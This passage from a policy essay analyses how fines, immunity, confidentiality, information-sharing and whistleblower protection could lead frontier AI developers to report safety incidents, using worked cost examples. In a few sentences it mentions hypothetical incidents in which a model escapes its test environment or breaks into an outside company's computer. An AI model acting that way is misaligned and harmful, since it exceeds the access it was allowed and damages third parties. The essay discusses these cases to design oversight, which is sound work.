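With a 20% chance of discovery, the state fine will get developers to report only incidents that cost them less than $250,000 to disclose. A few weeks of lawyers' and engineers' time could cost that much. New York's $3 million fine for later violations raises the limit only to $750,000. The European fine works for disclosure costs up to $150 million, if developers believe the Commission would impose the maximum.

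The fall in share value after a disclosed cyberattack gives a rough idea of the cost of bad publicity. For a developer worth $100 billion, a fall of 0.72% is a loss of $720 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, neither fine would be large enough to outweigh that loss. Investors may react less to one incident at a very large company, and they can't react to a report that is kept confidential.

To compare the alternatives to a larger fine, suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million, the fine for hiding it is also $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. Hiding then costs the developer $400,000 on average, which is $600,000 less than reporting. A government could make the two equal in any of these ways:

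- pay the developer $600,000 for the report;
- cut the disclosure cost to $250,000, for example by keeping the report confidential or by promising not to penalise what it reveals;
- raise the chance of discovery to 50%, for example by protecting employees who come forward;
- raise the fine to $4 million.

### Immunity for the report but not for the harm

One objection to immunity is that it removes a developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to isolate its test systems better, cutting the chance of a break-in at another company from 10% to 5%. A break-in would cause that company $100 million in damage. If the developer has to pay for the damage, better isolation saves it $5 million on average, so it spends the $2 million. If it can avoid paying by filing a report, it has no financial reason to do so.

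Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory results support this worry, because students took less care when the fine for reporting an accident was low.

The usual reply is that immunity can leave victims free to sue. The regulator could promise not to fine the developer for what the report reveals, or not to use the report as evidence against it. In the example, the developer would still owe the other company $100 million and would still have a reason to isolate its tests. The aviation scheme has a similar limit, since pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting a near miss but not by reporting an accident.

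This answers the objection, but it makes reporting more expensive. If the victim learns of the break-in from the report, that adds $100 million to the developer's cost of disclosing. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine for hiding the incident would have to be at least $400 million. The European maximum in the example is high enough, but the state fines are far too low. If the regulator keeps the report from the victim to avoid this added cost, the developer still owes the money in theory but may never have to pay it.

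The best solution is probably to treat incidents differently according to whether they harmed anyone outside the developer. If an incident did, the law should require the developer to tell the victims, and the fine for not telling them should outweigh the damages the developer would avoid by staying silent. If it harmed no one outside, a developer that reports it should get immunity from regulatory fines. Immunity has a much smaller downside in these cases because there are no victims to compensate, and these are also the incidents that outsiders are least likely to find. It could still make developers somewhat less careful, because they would no longer fear a fine for the mistake itself, so it should depend on the developer fixing the cause.

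Some of the aviation scheme's other conditions would transfer easily to AI. A developer could lose its immunity if it had deliberately switched off a safeguard or missed the deadline. The five-year bar would work badly, because a large developer runs so many tests that it might soon commit a violation. It would then have no immunity for the next five years, and more reason to hide its mistakes. A narrower bar on repeated incidents with the same cause would avoid this.

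### Confidential channels

Confidentiality helps the developer only if it trusts the recipient not to leak the report. Outsiders may still discover the incident on their own, and reporting adds the risk of a leak. For the developer that would lose $720 million from publicity, a 5% chance of a leak costs about $29 million on average, because a leak makes a difference only in the 80% of cases where nobody else would have discovered the incident. With a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of discovery, not reporting costs only $200,000 in fines on average, so the developer would report only if it thought the chance of a leak was below about one in 2,900. Under the $600 million fine, it would accept a leak risk of up to about one in five.

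The FAA says that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the aviation reporting system under NASA's management, so a very low leak rate is possible. NASA achieves this partly by not keeping names. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI because only a few companies train the largest models, and a technical description of an incident could easily reveal which one was involved, whereas thousands of pilots might make the same mistake on the same approach. California's agency is also less separate from enforcement than NASA is, because it is part of the same state government as the Attorney General, who brings the penalty cases.

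The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, because companies will share less if telling other companies about a weakness obliges them to report it to the government. The Forum wants compulsory reports to cover precisely defined harms and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels.

This would spare regulators a flood of trivial reports, but it would also suit the Forum's members. The near miss before the TWA crash shows the danger of letting a company decide for itself who needs to know. Compulsory but confidential reporting with immunity would be better for the most serious near misses, such as a model that escaped its test environment but was stopped before it did damage.

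### Paying with money or with other firms' reports

Cash payments for incident reports could easily exceed the acquisition limit, because it might cost a developer very little to run riskier tests on its models until one misbehaved. If a regulator paid only for serious incidents, it would reward developers for having them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding developers with information rather than money. Developers would report their safety information, including near misses, to government bodies, other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' information about risks and remedies. Commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models, would go only to the government.

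A developer can't easily resell this benefit, and gains little by inventing incidents to get it. But like membership of the proposed chip agreements, the benefit doesn't grow with each disclosure. A developer could contribute a few harmless reports, withhold the embarrassing ones and still learn from everyone else's. The exchange would work better if other members could compare each developer's reports with what evaluators had found at the company.

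The Frontier Model Forum already runs a smaller exchange. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but this is its assessment of its own programme and doesn't show whether members share the incidents that would damage them most.

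### Protecting the people who know

Knowledge of a serious incident is hard to limit to a few people. The Forum says companies respond with technical, legal and security teams, and sometimes outside lawyers, forensic experts and cybersecurity contractors. Suppose 30 people know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. Together they raise the chance of discovery from 20% to about 56%. The $1 million fine is then enough to get a firm to disclose if disclosure costs it up to about $1.3 million, and the $600 million fine is enough for costs up to about $775 million.

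In practice, employees' decisions about whether to report wouldn't be independent, because a company that frightens one employee into silence frightens the others too. Protection against retaliation could therefore affect many of them at once, and it gives them no reason to invent or cause an incident.

California's law protects staff who assess or manage risk if they reasonably believe their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen explain that a wider rule protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of the law. Large developers must also let risk staff report anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. In the EU, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026.

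But a narrow definition of an incident also limits whistleblower protection. An engineer in California who sees a model break into an outside computer may have no violation to report if nobody was hurt and the developer followed its own framework. Neither rule clearly applies unless the engineer works on risk and can reasonably call the event a specific and substantial danger. A broader duty to report near misses would also protect that engineer, because the developer would break the law by not reporting the break-in.

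The engineer may also have caused the incident, perhaps by misconfiguring a test. A pilot in that position fears the FAA, but an engineer is more likely to fear the employer, who can fire them even if the government promises not to impose a fine. For AI staff to report their own mistakes as pilots do, the law would have to stop developers from punishing them for honest errors they report promptly.
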